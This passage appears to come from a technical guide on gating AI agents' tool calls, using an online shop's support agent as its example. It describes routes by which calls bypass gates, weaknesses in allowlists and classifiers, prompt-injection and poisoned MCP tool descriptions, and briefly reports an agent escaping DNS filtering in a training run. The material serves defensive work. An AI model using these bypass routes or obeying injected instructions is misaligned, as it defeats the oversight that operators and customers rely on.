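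A credential also often allows more than the task requires. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise one project's issues but holds a credential that can read many projects. The proxy can enforce the narrower limit only on requests it can interpret. If the shop's payment key also allows transfers to suppliers, the gate needs a rule for those too.

Many harmful actions need no credential, such as posting customer data on a public website or overwriting a local file. The table compares the designs on a few of the shop's routes. It assumes that the gate has approved any shell command that starts a script, and that the key is on the agent's machine except in the last column. The entries are inferred from where each control is placed and have not been tested.

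| What the agent does | Wrappers | Patched dispatcher and HTTP libraries | Proxy alone | Network, file and system-call rules | Key held only by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `refund_shipping`, which has no wrapper | runs silently | checked | runs silently | fails | payment service refuses |
| Starts a script that requests a refund | runs silently | runs silently | runs silently | fails | payment service refuses |
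| Starts a script that posts data on a public website | runs silently | runs silently | runs silently | fails | runs silently |
| Starts a script that overwrites a shared file | runs silently | runs silently | runs silently | fails | runs silently |
| Uses hosted web search | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |

The operating system's rules cover the most routes, but they are the hardest to set up and the easiest to weaken with exceptions. Keeping the key at the gate is a sensible first step for the shop, because refunds are the most damaging thing its agent can do. If someone later loosens the network rules to make a tool work, the payment service will still refuse a request sent directly by the agent.

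### What formal proof adds

Some gates come with a mathematical proof that they follow their rules. Khan proved four safety properties for a model of SoundGate's decision logic, including that it never releases the same action twice or releases one that a person has rejected. A model checker, which tries every possible order of events in a small system, examined about 75 million states and found no violation.

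These results are about a model of the program, so Khan also ran the model and the real program side by side on 12 million random operations and found no disagreements. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of disagreement is below about 1 in 4 million with 95% confidence, for operations of the kind tested.

The work found two mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. A randomised test showed that someone could resubmit a held action as needing no approval. The gate would release it, and a later approval would release it again. The model checker showed that if a rejection arrived after the gate had released an action, the gate recorded the action as both released and rejected.

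Proof can also reveal mistakes in a policy that looks harmless. Agenra's rules include permissions that run out. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system searches the permissions in that order. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file and the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one covers only A. The agent can then delete A a second time, which the original policy forbade, but can no longer delete B, which the original policy allowed.

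Agenra checks changes like this with Lean, a language for writing programs and proving statements about them. The researchers wrote 51 policy changes, of which 21 kept every required task possible. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the other 30. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, Agenra certified a change that let an agent send a second report, because every old task still worked.

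None of this proves that calls reach the gate. Khan's theorem assumes that every action waits for a release, and the kernel rules meet that condition only for the processes and channels they cover. Agenra likewise assumes complete mediation. It also relies on the Python code that translates policies and runs the tools, and on developers to declare what each tool does. In one test, the researchers registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, and the verified monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) verifies a policy engine for shell commands but still relies on the kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy around that engine.

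A proof of the gate's logic would be useful to the shop once no tool call can bypass the gate. If `refund_shipping` bypasses it, the proof doesn't protect that call.

### Testing the confinement

A rule can be in the configuration and still not apply. Someone may start a tool outside the confined group, or add an exception for one service and forget to remove it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run got past DNS filtering, which is meant to control which internet names a program can look up.

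The developers can test their confinement with a stand-in tool like Khan's, started the same way as the real tools. It should try to contact an outside address, look up a domain name, reach another program on the machine, write outside its folder and ask the payment service for a refund on a test order. Every attempt should fail. A program started from the shell should then repeat these attempts, because the restrictions must also cover anything the agent launches.

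As with the negative probes, the developers should check that the same attempts succeed on a test machine without the restrictions. They also need to send one permitted call through the gate, because a tool that can't do anything would pass the rest of the test.

This check is quick enough to run each time before the agent starts, and the agent should not start if any forbidden attempt succeeds. But the stand-in tool tries only the channels its author thought of, so the developers still need to match the payment service's log against the gate's.

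## Allowlists and default-deny

Even if the shop's developers have closed every other route, so that each tool call reaches the gate, the gate still needs a rule for calls to tools that nobody has granted. The colleague's MCP server has one such tool, `export_contacts`, which copies customers' addresses to a file. Many systems use an allowlist for this, but settings with that name can do very different things.

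### Visible, callable and pre-approved

A tool is visible if the model receives its name or definition. It is callable if a call to it can run, and pre-approved if the call can run without anyone having to approve it first. A list may control any one of these properties without changing the others.

| Tool at the shop | Visible | Callable | Pre-approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | yes | yes | yes |
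| `refund`, which needs a manager's approval | yes | yes, once approved | no |
| `export_contacts`, connected but not granted | yes | no | no |
| `send_email`, hidden from the model but still in an unguarded dispatcher | no | yes | yes |

The Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents on the software behind the coding agent Claude Code, has separate options for some of these states. Anthropic distinguishes "availability" (whether a tool appears in the model's context) from "permission" (whether the software approves a call). A tool can have one without the other. According to Anthropic, if a developer connects an MCP server and grants nothing, the model sees that the server's tools exist but can't call them.

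### The decision as a function

A gate can make its decision from a list of denials, a list of grants and a default. If denials take priority, the function is:

*decision(call) =*

- *refuse*, if a denial matches the call;
- *run*, if a grant matches and no denial does;
- *the default*, if neither matches.

The default may be to run the call, ask somebody or refuse. Comparing the two extremes shows how much depends on it:

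*default run: calls that run = all calls − denied calls*

*default refuse: calls that run = granted calls − denied calls*

If the gate runs unlisted calls by default, developers could delete the whole allowlist and the gate would still let through the same calls. An allowlist restricts calls only if the gate refuses unlisted ones by default, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

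If the default is to ask, the allowlist only determines which calls skip the question, and protection against the rest depends on the user's answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may be reasonable, but a prompt that users almost always accept is not much like a default of refusal. When a user approves a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code usually also saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository. An allowlist can grow this way one prompt at a time, without anyone reviewing the whole list.

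The default for an unlisted tool can also be a model's judgement. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions and allows or blocks them. If Anthropic's server runs the review and returns no verdict, the software refuses the call. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the model's decision on an unlisted tool is harder to predict than a fixed refusal.

Some gates combine rules from two people. In the proxy that Millstone and colleagues built, every call starts as denied, and only the data owner's rules can make it eligible to run. If "deny" ranks below "defer" (hold for an outside decision) and "defer" ranks below "permit", then:

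*outcome = the lower of the owner's result and the agent's result*

If an agent has no matching rule of its own, its rules default to "permit" here, so only the owner's rules are default-deny. If a team forgets to write rules for its agent, the agent gets everything the owner allows.

### Why denylists miss tools

A denylist blocks the tools on it and allows all others, so its author has to foresee every harmful tool. The shop's developers might deny the shell and `export_contacts`. If the server also has a tool called `sync_contacts` that sends the same addresses to another company, the gate allows the call because the developers didn't think to deny it.

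Rules that deny shell commands have a similar problem. Claude Code matches these rules against the text of the command, but the same program can usually be started in several ways. Anthropic tells developers that such a rule covers the form of the command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Mistakes in a denylist are also hard to notice, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out. In the Claude Agent SDK, for example, a rule that forbids writing to a folder has to name the tool `Edit`. Anthropic explains that the same rule written for `Write` matches no call. Claude Code warns at start-up about a denial with an unrecognised tool name, but Anthropic exempts names that contain an underscore. The full name of every MCP tool contains underscores, as in `mcp__crm__export_contacts`, so a misspelt denial of an MCP tool would presumably produce no warning.

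Claude Code's wildcard rules reduce the damage from a careless allow rule. A deny rule can match every MCP tool on every server, but an allow rule can use a wildcard only after the exact name of one server, and Claude Code ignores an allow rule of `*`.

Denials are useful alongside default-deny because they override a grant that is too broad, but they can't have exceptions. Claude Code checks denials first, then rules that require asking the user, then grants, and a more specific rule gets no priority. If the shop's developers deny all MCP tools, they can't then grant one of them. To permit a single MCP tool, they have to grant that tool and let the default refuse the others, without a rule that denies them all.

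### Six steps in the Claude Agent SDK

In the Claude Agent SDK, the default depends on several settings. Anthropic documented the following order in November 2026:

1. Hooks run. These are the developer's own functions, and one can refuse the call or pass it on. A hook that returns "allow" doesn't skip the next two steps.
2. The software checks the deny rules, which come from the option `disallowed_tools` and from settings files. A match refuses the call in every mode.
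3. It checks the ask rules. A match sends the call to `canUseTool`, a callback that the developer supplies to make decisions while the agent runs.
4. It applies the permission mode. The mode `bypassPermissions` approves nearly every call that gets this far, while `default` and `dontAsk` pass the call on.
5. It checks the allow rules, which come from `allowed_tools` and from settings files. A match approves the call. The software also approves calls that need no permission at this step, such as reading a file in the agent's working directory.
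6. It asks `canUseTool` about any call that remains. In `dontAsk` mode it skips the callback and refuses the call, including calls that matched an ask rule at step 3.

The table gives the documented outcomes for four kinds of call. These outcomes apply when no hook, deny rule or ask rule decides the call, and the listed tool has a plain entry in `allowed_tools`.

| Call | `default` | `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` |
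|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tool | runs | runs | runs |
| Unlisted shell command that changes files | goes to the callback | refused | runs |
| Unlisted MCP tool | goes to the callback | refused | runs |
| Unlisted shell command that the software recognises as read-only | runs | runs | runs |

If the developer hasn't supplied a callback, `default` mode refuses the calls that would have gone to it. Developers who rely on this should set the mode explicitly. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, some runs with no stated mode could start in auto mode.

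The table leaves out some special cases. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that no mode approves automatically, including deleting the user's home directory and calling an MCP tool that its server has marked as needing a person. A call to an allowlisted tool may therefore wait for an answer or fail if it is one of these actions. Mods, a type of installed extension, can approve some calls that `dontAsk` would otherwise refuse.

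In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described five steps, with no separate step for ask rules. The order may change again, so developers should check it for the version they use.

### What `allowed_tools` controls

`allowed_tools` pre-approves the tools it lists, though its name suggests that an agent may use no others. Unlisted tools remain available to the model, and the mode and the callback determine whether calls to them run. In Anthropic's example, a developer lists only `Read` and selects `bypassPermissions`. The agent can still run shell commands and write files because the mode approves those calls at step 4, before the software checks the list.

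Adding a tool to an allowlist can also remove a check. Suppose the shop's gate is a `canUseTool` callback that asks a manager about any refund over 100 pounds. A developer then adds the refund tool to `allowed_tools`, thinking that the agent can't use it otherwise. Refund calls now match an allow rule at step 5 and never reach the callback, so the path is ungated and the agent can refund 500 pounds without asking anyone.

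The TypeScript SDK issues a `CLAUDE_SDK_CAN_USE_TOOL_SHADOWED` warning when a callback is used with an entry that is only a tool name or with `bypassPermissions`. The warning appears once and blocks nothing. It doesn't cover entries limited to certain arguments or allow rules in settings files, although these can also keep calls from reaching the callback. A rule that a colleague saved from a prompt months ago could do this if the application loads that settings file.

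In TypeScript, developers can mark one of their own tools `always_ask` so that no allow rule approves its calls. But `auto`, `plan` and `bypassPermissions` modes can still approve such a call before the callback runs.

Pairing `allowed_tools` with `dontAsk` comes closest to default-deny. In September 2026, Anthropic summarised `dontAsk` as running "Only pre-approved tools" and recommended it for automated jobs that need an exact allowlist. Anthropic's more detailed account in November included exceptions. The mode refuses calls that would otherwise prompt for permission, but calls that need no prompt still run, whether or not the tool is on the list. These include read-only shell commands, file reads in the working directory and calls to `Agent`, the tool that starts a subagent.

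These exceptions might matter at the shop, because a support agent whose list contained only the order lookup could still read any file in its working directory, including one that held the payment key. The developers could hide the built-in tools by putting their plain names in `disallowed_tools`. To block a particular read-only command, they could also use an ask rule, because `dontAsk` refuses calls that match such a rule.

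### The hook that sees every call

A `PreToolUse` hook runs at step 1, before the software has approved anything, so it also runs on the calls that the callback misses, including those that an allow rule or `bypassPermissions` would approve and those that need no permission. To cover every tool, the developer has to register the hook without a matcher, a pattern that limits a hook to certain tool names. In an example from Anthropic, a hook protects a settings file from the `Write` and `Edit` tools, but it doesn't run if the model writes the same file with a shell command.

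The shop's developers could use this hook to enforce a real allowlist. It would refuse any call whose tool name is not on their list, whatever the permission mode. The list would probably have to include some of the SDK's own tools, such as `ToolSearch`, which the model uses to load tool definitions when it needs them. If hooks disagree, a refusal takes priority, so another hook can't undo theirs.

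The developers also need to plan for hook failures. If the hook raises an error or returns nothing, Anthropic's software lets the call continue to the remaining steps by default. With `bypassPermissions`, that usually means the call runs. Recent versions have a setting, `onFailure: "block"` in TypeScript, that blocks the call instead. A hook that exceeds its time limit blocks the call even without this setting. The developers should also avoid catching errors inside the hook and returning an empty answer, because the software treats an empty answer as no objection.

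### Putting the allowlist in the prompt

Developers sometimes write the allowlist into the model's instructions and rely on the model to obey it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compares this with a proxy that filters the tools. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher who also built the proxy.

Uppala assembled 507 tool definitions modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and gave each a tag for its domain, such as payments or analytics. Each test placed an agent in one domain and gave it a task for which a tool from a forbidden domain looked like the best choice. There were 200 handwritten tasks, 50 for each of four types of attack:

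- direct injection names the forbidden operation;
- indirect instruction implies the operation without naming it;
- role escalation claims a rank or approval that overrides the restriction;
- multi-step deception puts a harmless request before the forbidden one.

Each model did the tasks under three conditions. In the unfiltered condition, it received the tools of both domains and no guidance. In the prompted condition, it received the same tools plus a list of the permitted ones and an instruction to call no others. In the governed condition, the proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model received the list. The main measure was the unauthorised invocation rate:

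*unauthorised invocation rate = tasks in which the model selects a forbidden tool ÷ all tasks*

Despite its name, this rate counts the model's selections, not calls that ran. The table shows the rate without guidance and then with the list in the prompt.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 52% → 34% | 62% → 6% | 58% → 12% |
| Indirect instruction | 52% → 58% | 82% → 6% | 82% → 12% |
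| Role escalation | 56% → 34% | 84% → 4% | 96% → 22% |
| Multi-step deception | 34% → 22% | 36% → 0% | 38% → 0% |
| All attacks | 48.5% → 37.0% | 66.0% → 4.0% | 68.5% → 11.5% |

With the proxy, the rate was 0% for every model and attack. The list in the prompt lowered the overall rate for all three models, but not to zero, and Qwen did slightly worse on indirect instructions with the list than without it. Uppala concludes that even the strongest prompt left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked. However, Uppala tested only one prompt and acknowledges that a better one might work better.

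These rates also come from adversarial tasks, so 37% doesn't estimate how often an agent would break the rule in ordinary work. Uppala also required the model to call a tool every time, so it couldn't decline. In a further test, the models could choose not to call anything, and 100 of the requests needed a tool that the agent wasn't permitted to use. With the list in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call for 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's 11.5% might therefore have been much lower if it had been free to decline. But Haiku also completed fewer than a fifth of the permitted requests in every condition, so the 99% isn't clear evidence that it was carefully following the list.

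The three models are small or relatively inexpensive, and newer ones may follow such a list more closely. Three models are also too few to support Uppala's claim that compliance is not reliably related to general capability.

Another experiment found a similar pattern with privacy instructions. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five DeepSeek and Claude configurations made-up customer profiles. They checked whether each model copied private details into a tool call after a document claimed that the details were required. The share of calls that disclosed private details fell from 66.7% under the weakest privacy instructions to 26.7% under the strictest. Under the strictest instructions, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed private details in 8 of 18 calls. The samples are small, but the results also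 suggest that a prompt that works for one model can fail for another.

### Why the proxy's rate is zero

The proxy's 0% follows from its design. When an agent asks for its tools, it presents a signed token that states its role. The proxy looks up which tags that role may use and returns only tools with at least one of those tags. Let *A* be the set of permitted tools and *L* the list that the model receives:

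1. The filter ensures that every tool in *L* is also in *A*.
2. The test requires the model to select a tool from *L*.
3. The selected tool is therefore in *A*, so the numerator of the rate is zero.

This argument does not depend on any property of the model, so a model more vulnerable to attack would also have scored 0%. Running the tasks could have revealed a bug in the filter but could not have measured how well a model resists an attack.

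In real use, a model might name a tool it never received, so the proxy checks the tool's tags again before sending the call to a server. Together, the two checks ensure that the proxy forwards only calls to tools in *A*. The 0% result doesn't reflect the second check, because it counts selections from a list that was already filtered.

The result also depends on Uppala's threat model, which assumes that the token issuer is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. The proxy offers no protection if someone steals the token-signing key or plants a malicious tool description. It also doesn't cover an agent that passes work to a second agent with wider permissions.

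Under the rule that Uppala describes, a role can use any tool that shares at least one of its tags. A tool without tags matches no role, so the proxy refuses it, as default-deny requires. But a tool tagged for both customer records and payments would be available to an agent whose role has only the customer records tag. A stricter rule would require the role to have all of a tool's tags.

The filter had no consistent effect on ordinary work. On 140 permitted requests, Llama's success rate was 82% with the proxy and 78% with the list in the prompt, while Qwen's was 49% with the proxy and 61% with the list. The proxy never refused a permitted call, so these differences probably come from the models choosing among different sets of tools. In a separate speed test on one machine, returning a tool list took about 1.5 milliseconds. Uppala estimates that putting a list of 500 tools in the prompt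 would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

### Hidden tools that can still run

Filtering the list of tools sent to the model makes a forbidden call less likely, but doesn't prevent one if the dispatcher would still run the tool. In OpenAI's sample dispatcher, any call named `send_email` runs the e-mail function, whether or not the request to the model included the tool's definition.

The model may still know a hidden tool's name because it received the definition earlier in the conversation, read the name in a document or hostile message, or guessed it. Other code may also call the tool without consulting the model's list. This is why Millstone and colleagues warned against relying on hiding a tool to prevent calls to it.

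A denial in Claude Code can both hide a tool from the model and block calls to it. If the developer denies a tool by its plain name, Claude Code removes it from the model's context. If the developer adds the denial during a session, the tool is blocked from the model's next call onwards, even though the model has already seen its definition. A denial limited to certain arguments leaves the tool visible and blocks only the matching calls.

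If a refused tool stays visible to the model, the gate's log shows when the model tried to use it, which may be an early sign of a hostile message. But the tool's definition takes up space in the prompt, and the model may waste time on calls that can't succeed. The shop would do better to both hide and refuse a tool that the support agent never needs, such as `export_contacts`. The developers can generate the model's tool list from the gate's grants so that the two agree, then confirm with a negative probe that the gate refuses `export_contacts`.

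## New, changed and renamed tools

The shop's gate refuses `export_contacts` because that name isn't on its allowlist. But the people who run the MCP server choose the names of its tools. If their next release offers the same export function under the name `lookup_customer`, which the shop's developers allowed last month, the gate will let it run. So how well an allowlist protects the shop depends on what each entry identifies.

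### What an allowlist entry grants

The developers could write the entry for `lookup_customer` to match the name alone, the name on one server, one version of the tool, or a fixed definition, which is the exact description and schema that somebody reviewed. The table shows how a default-deny gate would treat each kind of entry in four awkward cases.

| The entry grants | Two servers offer the same name | The definition changes after approval | The entry contains a wildcard | The model invents a name |
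|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name | either tool runs | runs | admits new tools on any server | refused, unless a wildcard matches |
| A name on one server | only that server's tool runs | runs | admits that server's new tools | refused, unless a wildcard matches |
| A version on one server | only that server's tool runs | refused only if the version changes too | admits future versions | refused, unless a wildcard matches |
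| A fixed definition on one server | only that server's tool runs | refused until somebody approves it | not possible | refused |

The shop can prefix each tool name with a server identifier to tell servers apart, but the Model Context Protocol specification warns that the names servers give themselves may not be unique. The shop's application should therefore assign the identifier, which it can tie to the server's web address or to the command that starts the server.

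Versions are of limited use because an MCP tool definition has no version field. A server's operator can put a version in a tool's name, as in the specification's example `DATA_EXPORT_v2`, but can also change the tool and keep the name. With a local server, the developers can install one release and turn off automatic updates, so that the version identifies code on their own machine.

A wildcard entry allows tools that don't exist yet. If the developers allow everything on the colleague's server because its three tools look harmless, they also allow any tool its operator adds later. An entry for a fixed definition can't do this, because the definition has to be written before anyone can review it.

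Models sometimes call tools that don't exist. Default-deny blocks most of these calls, but an invented name may match a wildcard. The gate then passes the call on and the server returns an error, which does no harm until somebody creates a tool with that name. The gate and the dispatcher also have to read names the same way. MCP names are case-sensitive, so a gate that ignores case would extend a grant for `getUser` to a different tool, `getuser`. If the dispatcher corrects misspelt names, it should do so before the gate decides. Otherwise the dispatcher will run a different tool from the one the gate checked.

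A rename made in good faith also breaks rules that match tools by name. If the operator renames `lookup_customer` to `find_customer`, the grant for the old name no longer matches and the support agent can't look up customers. A denial stops matching too, so a gate that allows unlisted tools would let the renamed tool run.

### Detecting a changed definition

A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and even a one-character change in the data almost certainly produces a different code. The developers could use hashes to check tool definitions as follows:

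1. Request the server's full list with the agent's own credentials. The list can arrive in several pages, and the specification allows a server to offer different tools to callers with different permissions. A developer's personal account might therefore return the wrong list.
2. Put each definition into a standard form, because two copies with the same content can differ in spacing or in the order of their fields.
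3. Calculate a hash over the whole definition, including the display title, the description, both schemas and the annotations.
4. Once somebody has read and approved the definition, store the hash with the server's identifier.
5. Repeat the first three steps whenever the client fetches the list, and withhold any tool whose hash doesn't match.

The server's identifier matters here too, because two servers can offer tools with identical definitions and therefore identical hashes.

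The hash has to cover the tool's description because the model reads it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool's documentation is supposed to change an agent's behavior by teaching it how to use the tool. That makes hostile instructions in a description hard to separate from useful ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a malicious MCP server that leaks private data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions.

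Attacks through poisoned MCP tools often succeed. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark of 438 such attacks. Without a defence, 66% of the attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2, 36% against GPT-5.4 and 10% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the paper's gate, ClawGuard, the rates fell to 16%, 13% and zero. ClawGuard checks the calls a model makes and doesn't rely on spotting a changed description. A hash would protect against a description that turned hostile after approval, but not against one that was already hostile when a careless reviewer approved it.

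Hashes also produce false alarms. Correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash, just as adding a hostile instruction does, and a server that puts the current date in a description will fail the check every day. The software should show reviewers the old and new text side by side, or they will start approving changes without reading them.

A more serious limit is that a tool can change its behaviour while its definition stays the same. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with web pages, where a check called Subresource Integrity confirms that a third-party script hasn't changed since the page's developer approved it. The browser hashes the same script that it runs. An MCP client can hash only the server's description of a program, and if the server is remote, the program runs on someone else's machine. If `lookup_customer` starts sending a copy of every query to an advertising company,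 its hash won't change as long as its name, description and schema stay the same.

For a local server, the developers can also hash the installed program, but it may still contact a remote service that changes. For a remote server, they have to limit the damage in other ways, such as giving the tool access to as little customer data as possible.

An MCP call gives the tool's name and arguments but doesn't identify the definition that the model read. A server could therefore change the tool just after the client has checked the list and still accept the call. Checking the list more often shortens the time in which this can happen but can't eliminate it.

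### Tools that arrive during a session

Under the current MCP specification, a client has to subscribe to be notified when a server's tools change. The notification doesn't include what changed, so the client still has to fetch the tool list and work out what is different.

The subscription is new. In the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), a server that supported change notices was supposed to send them without a subscription. A client that doesn't subscribe can now miss a change until it next fetches the list. A subscribed client can miss one too, because the specification recommends the notice but doesn't require it. A gate should check early when a notice arrives and still make its regular checks when none does.

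Clients can also ignore the notices they receive. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users discuss the editor's failure to act on them during a session. One post gives three reasons why a server might add tools after it has started:

- It offers a single discovery tool at first and adds the rest when the user or agent asks for them.
- It offers a login tool and then adds the tools for that user.
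- It detects what kind of project the user has opened and adds tools to suit it.

All three save space in the model's context. But the July 2026 specification no longer allows a server's list to vary between connections or change as a side effect of another request on the same connection. This seems to rule out the discovery and login patterns as the post describes them. A server can still choose which tools to list based on the credentials sent with each request. That is easier to control, because the same credentials should produce the same list until the server's tools themselves change.

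Agents differ in how they handle new tools. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and recorded when their tool sets could change.

| When the tool set can change | Agents |
|---|---|
| Never after start-up | Aider, Agentless, AutoCodeRover, mini-swe-agent, DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools |
| Between phases of the work, with a fixed set for each | Prometheus |
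| Between attempts, depending on the configuration | SWE-agent, OpenHands |
| During a session | Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode |

Six of the 13 agents fix their tools at start-up, but this probably overstates how common fixed tools are in everyday use. Researchers run five of the six on benchmarks, and the sixth, Aider, gives its model no tools to call. The four that can add tools during a session are all products for working programmers. Rombaut studied one version of each agent, so some may have changed since.

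Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rebuilds its tool list before every request to the model and includes any changes on its MCP servers. Gemini CLI, from Google, can run an outside program that supplies new tool definitions. With agents like these, the gate has to check the list each time the agent rebuilds it.

Permissions can also change during a session. Codex CLI has a tool that lets the model ask for more access to the machine, so the developers need to control who answers those requests as well as which tools appear.

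### What to do with an unlisted tool

When a call doesn't match any grant, the gate can refuse it, ask the user, hold it for a reviewer or let a classifier decide.

Refusal is the most predictable response, and the only one that works the same way when nobody is monitoring the agent. But a strict gate can block a lot of legitimate work. In the tests described earlier, the Redpanda proxy and FORGE's policy each reduced the share of completed tasks by roughly 20 percentage points. Those gates also refused calls to known tools because of the data involved, so the figures don't isolate the effect of refusing unlisted tools. A clear error message helps, since the agent can then try a permitted tool instead of giving up.

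Asking the user keeps the work moving if the user understands the question. A programmer may know whether a new tool belongs in the project, but the shop's customers can't judge whether `sync_contacts` is safe and shouldn't have the authority to approve it. Frequent questions also tire people. Claude Code users already accept most permission prompts, and someone who has just approved twenty harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

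Holding a call gives the decision to someone with more time or knowledge. ClawGuard compares the command, file path or network address in each call with lists of permitted and forbidden patterns. It refuses the call if any part matches a forbidden pattern. If a part matches neither list, the agent pauses and ClawGuard holds the call in a queue for the user. ClawGuard blocks the call if the user rejects it or doesn't answer in time, so the gate fails closed.

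To make their security tests repeatable, Zhao and colleagues automatically denied every request for approval, so they didn't test how well people use this queue. The low attack rates above come from the strictest possible setting, and a tired or hurried user would probably let more attacks through.

Holding tools for review works better than holding single calls. When a new tool appears, the shop's gate could hide it from the model, refuse calls to it and send its definition to a developer. The agent can carry on with its other tools, and the developer reviews one definition instead of every call. MCP clients already do something similar with malformed tools. If a tool's definition breaks certain rules about HTTP headers, a client that uses the HTTP transport must leave that tool out and should log a warning, but it can keep the server's other tools. The drawback of holding tools is that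 a useful one may wait until Monday for a review.

A classifier responds immediately and, unlike a human reviewer, doesn't get tired. According to Rombaut, Codex CLI has a second model that scores the risk of each call from 0 to 100 and blocks calls that score above 80. ClawGuard uses a model to judge skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. It stores a favourable verdict for that exact content and inspects the skill again if the content changes, much like a grant for a fixed definition. Zhao and colleagues say in their introduction that a person must also confirm a new skill, but their detailed procedure leaves the decision to the model.

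A classifier's mistakes go both ways. Son's Governed MCP, which relies partly on a language model, missed some dangerous calls and stopped 14% of the harmless ones. Christodorescu and colleagues object to relying on such a component at all, because an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds would be:

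*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

After 100 attempts, this is about 63% if the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same text may fail every time and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it.

For the shop, the best combination seems to be refusing unlisted calls and sending new tool definitions to a developer for review. A classifier could help sort the review queue, where its mistakes would waste time but wouldn't let an unreviewed tool run.

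### Progent: grants for a single task

An allowlist for the whole agent has to cover every job the agent might do, so most of its permissions are unnecessary at any given moment. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that gives the agent a separate policy for each task.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of recipients or a text pattern. Progent checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message. The default is an error message containing the reason, the user's task and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

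People can't write a new policy for every request, so a language model does it. It reads the user's request and the tool definitions, then grants what the task seems to need. After a tool call, the model may propose changes based on what the agent has learned. This is risky because the tool's result may contain hostile text. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies before it applies a change. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* is a narrowing when:

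*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

Progent classifies a policy change as an expansion if the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. A change that removes five permissions and adds one can therefore be an expansion. Progent checks for such a call with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Expansions need approval, while all other changes, called narrowings, take effect automatically.

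In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail.

| What the agent reads | Change to the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's list, which asks for a summary of recent e-mails on Slack | allow reading e-mails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | expansion, needs approval |
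| The user's Slack name | allow Slack messages only to that name | narrowing, automatic |
| A hostile e-mail that asks for the inbox | allow sending e-mail to an outside address | expansion, needs approval |

Both expansions come from text in an e-mail. The solver can identify them as expansions but can't tell which one the user wants.

Shi and colleagues tested their own system on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks that place hostile instructions in tool results. They used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies.

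| Benchmark and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, updates with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, careful human review | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, updates with every expansion approved | 3.9% |
| ASB, rules written by people | 0% |

The researchers report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDojo, a fixed policy let agents use harmless read-only tools for any task, which probably prevented many mistaken refusals. A simpler defence that removed whole tools at the start of each task blocked more legitimate work and let more attacks through, because it couldn't allow or block a tool call based on its arguments.

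Progent formally guarantees that permissions never grow without approval. The main results don't test this guarantee, because the software approved every expansion automatically, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The 1.0% therefore depends on how well GPT-4o resisted hostile text when it wrote the updates. With other policy writers, the rate stayed below 5%. The 0% for human review also depends on the researchers' assumption that the reviewer would never approve a malicious recipient or unrestricted payments.

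Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so asking for approval only on expansions creates far fewer approval prompts than asking on every sensitive call. The remaining prompts cover the hard cases, in which the agent tries to do something new because of text it has just read.

The policy writer can also make mistakes before any hostile result arrives. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB did so because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, so the model allowed them. Shi and colleagues treat everything the model reads at this stage as trusted, including the tool definitions. That is reasonable for functions an organization wrote itself, but not for a server whose descriptions can change from one day to the next.

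The solver doesn't help with changed tools either. Progent's rules refer to a tool by its identifier, and the solver compares only which names and arguments the two policies allow. If the server replaces the function behind `lookup_customer`, the policy stays the same, so there is no expansion to approve. The shop would need to check definition hashes before Progent's model reads the list.

### Can anyone specify the right grants in advance?

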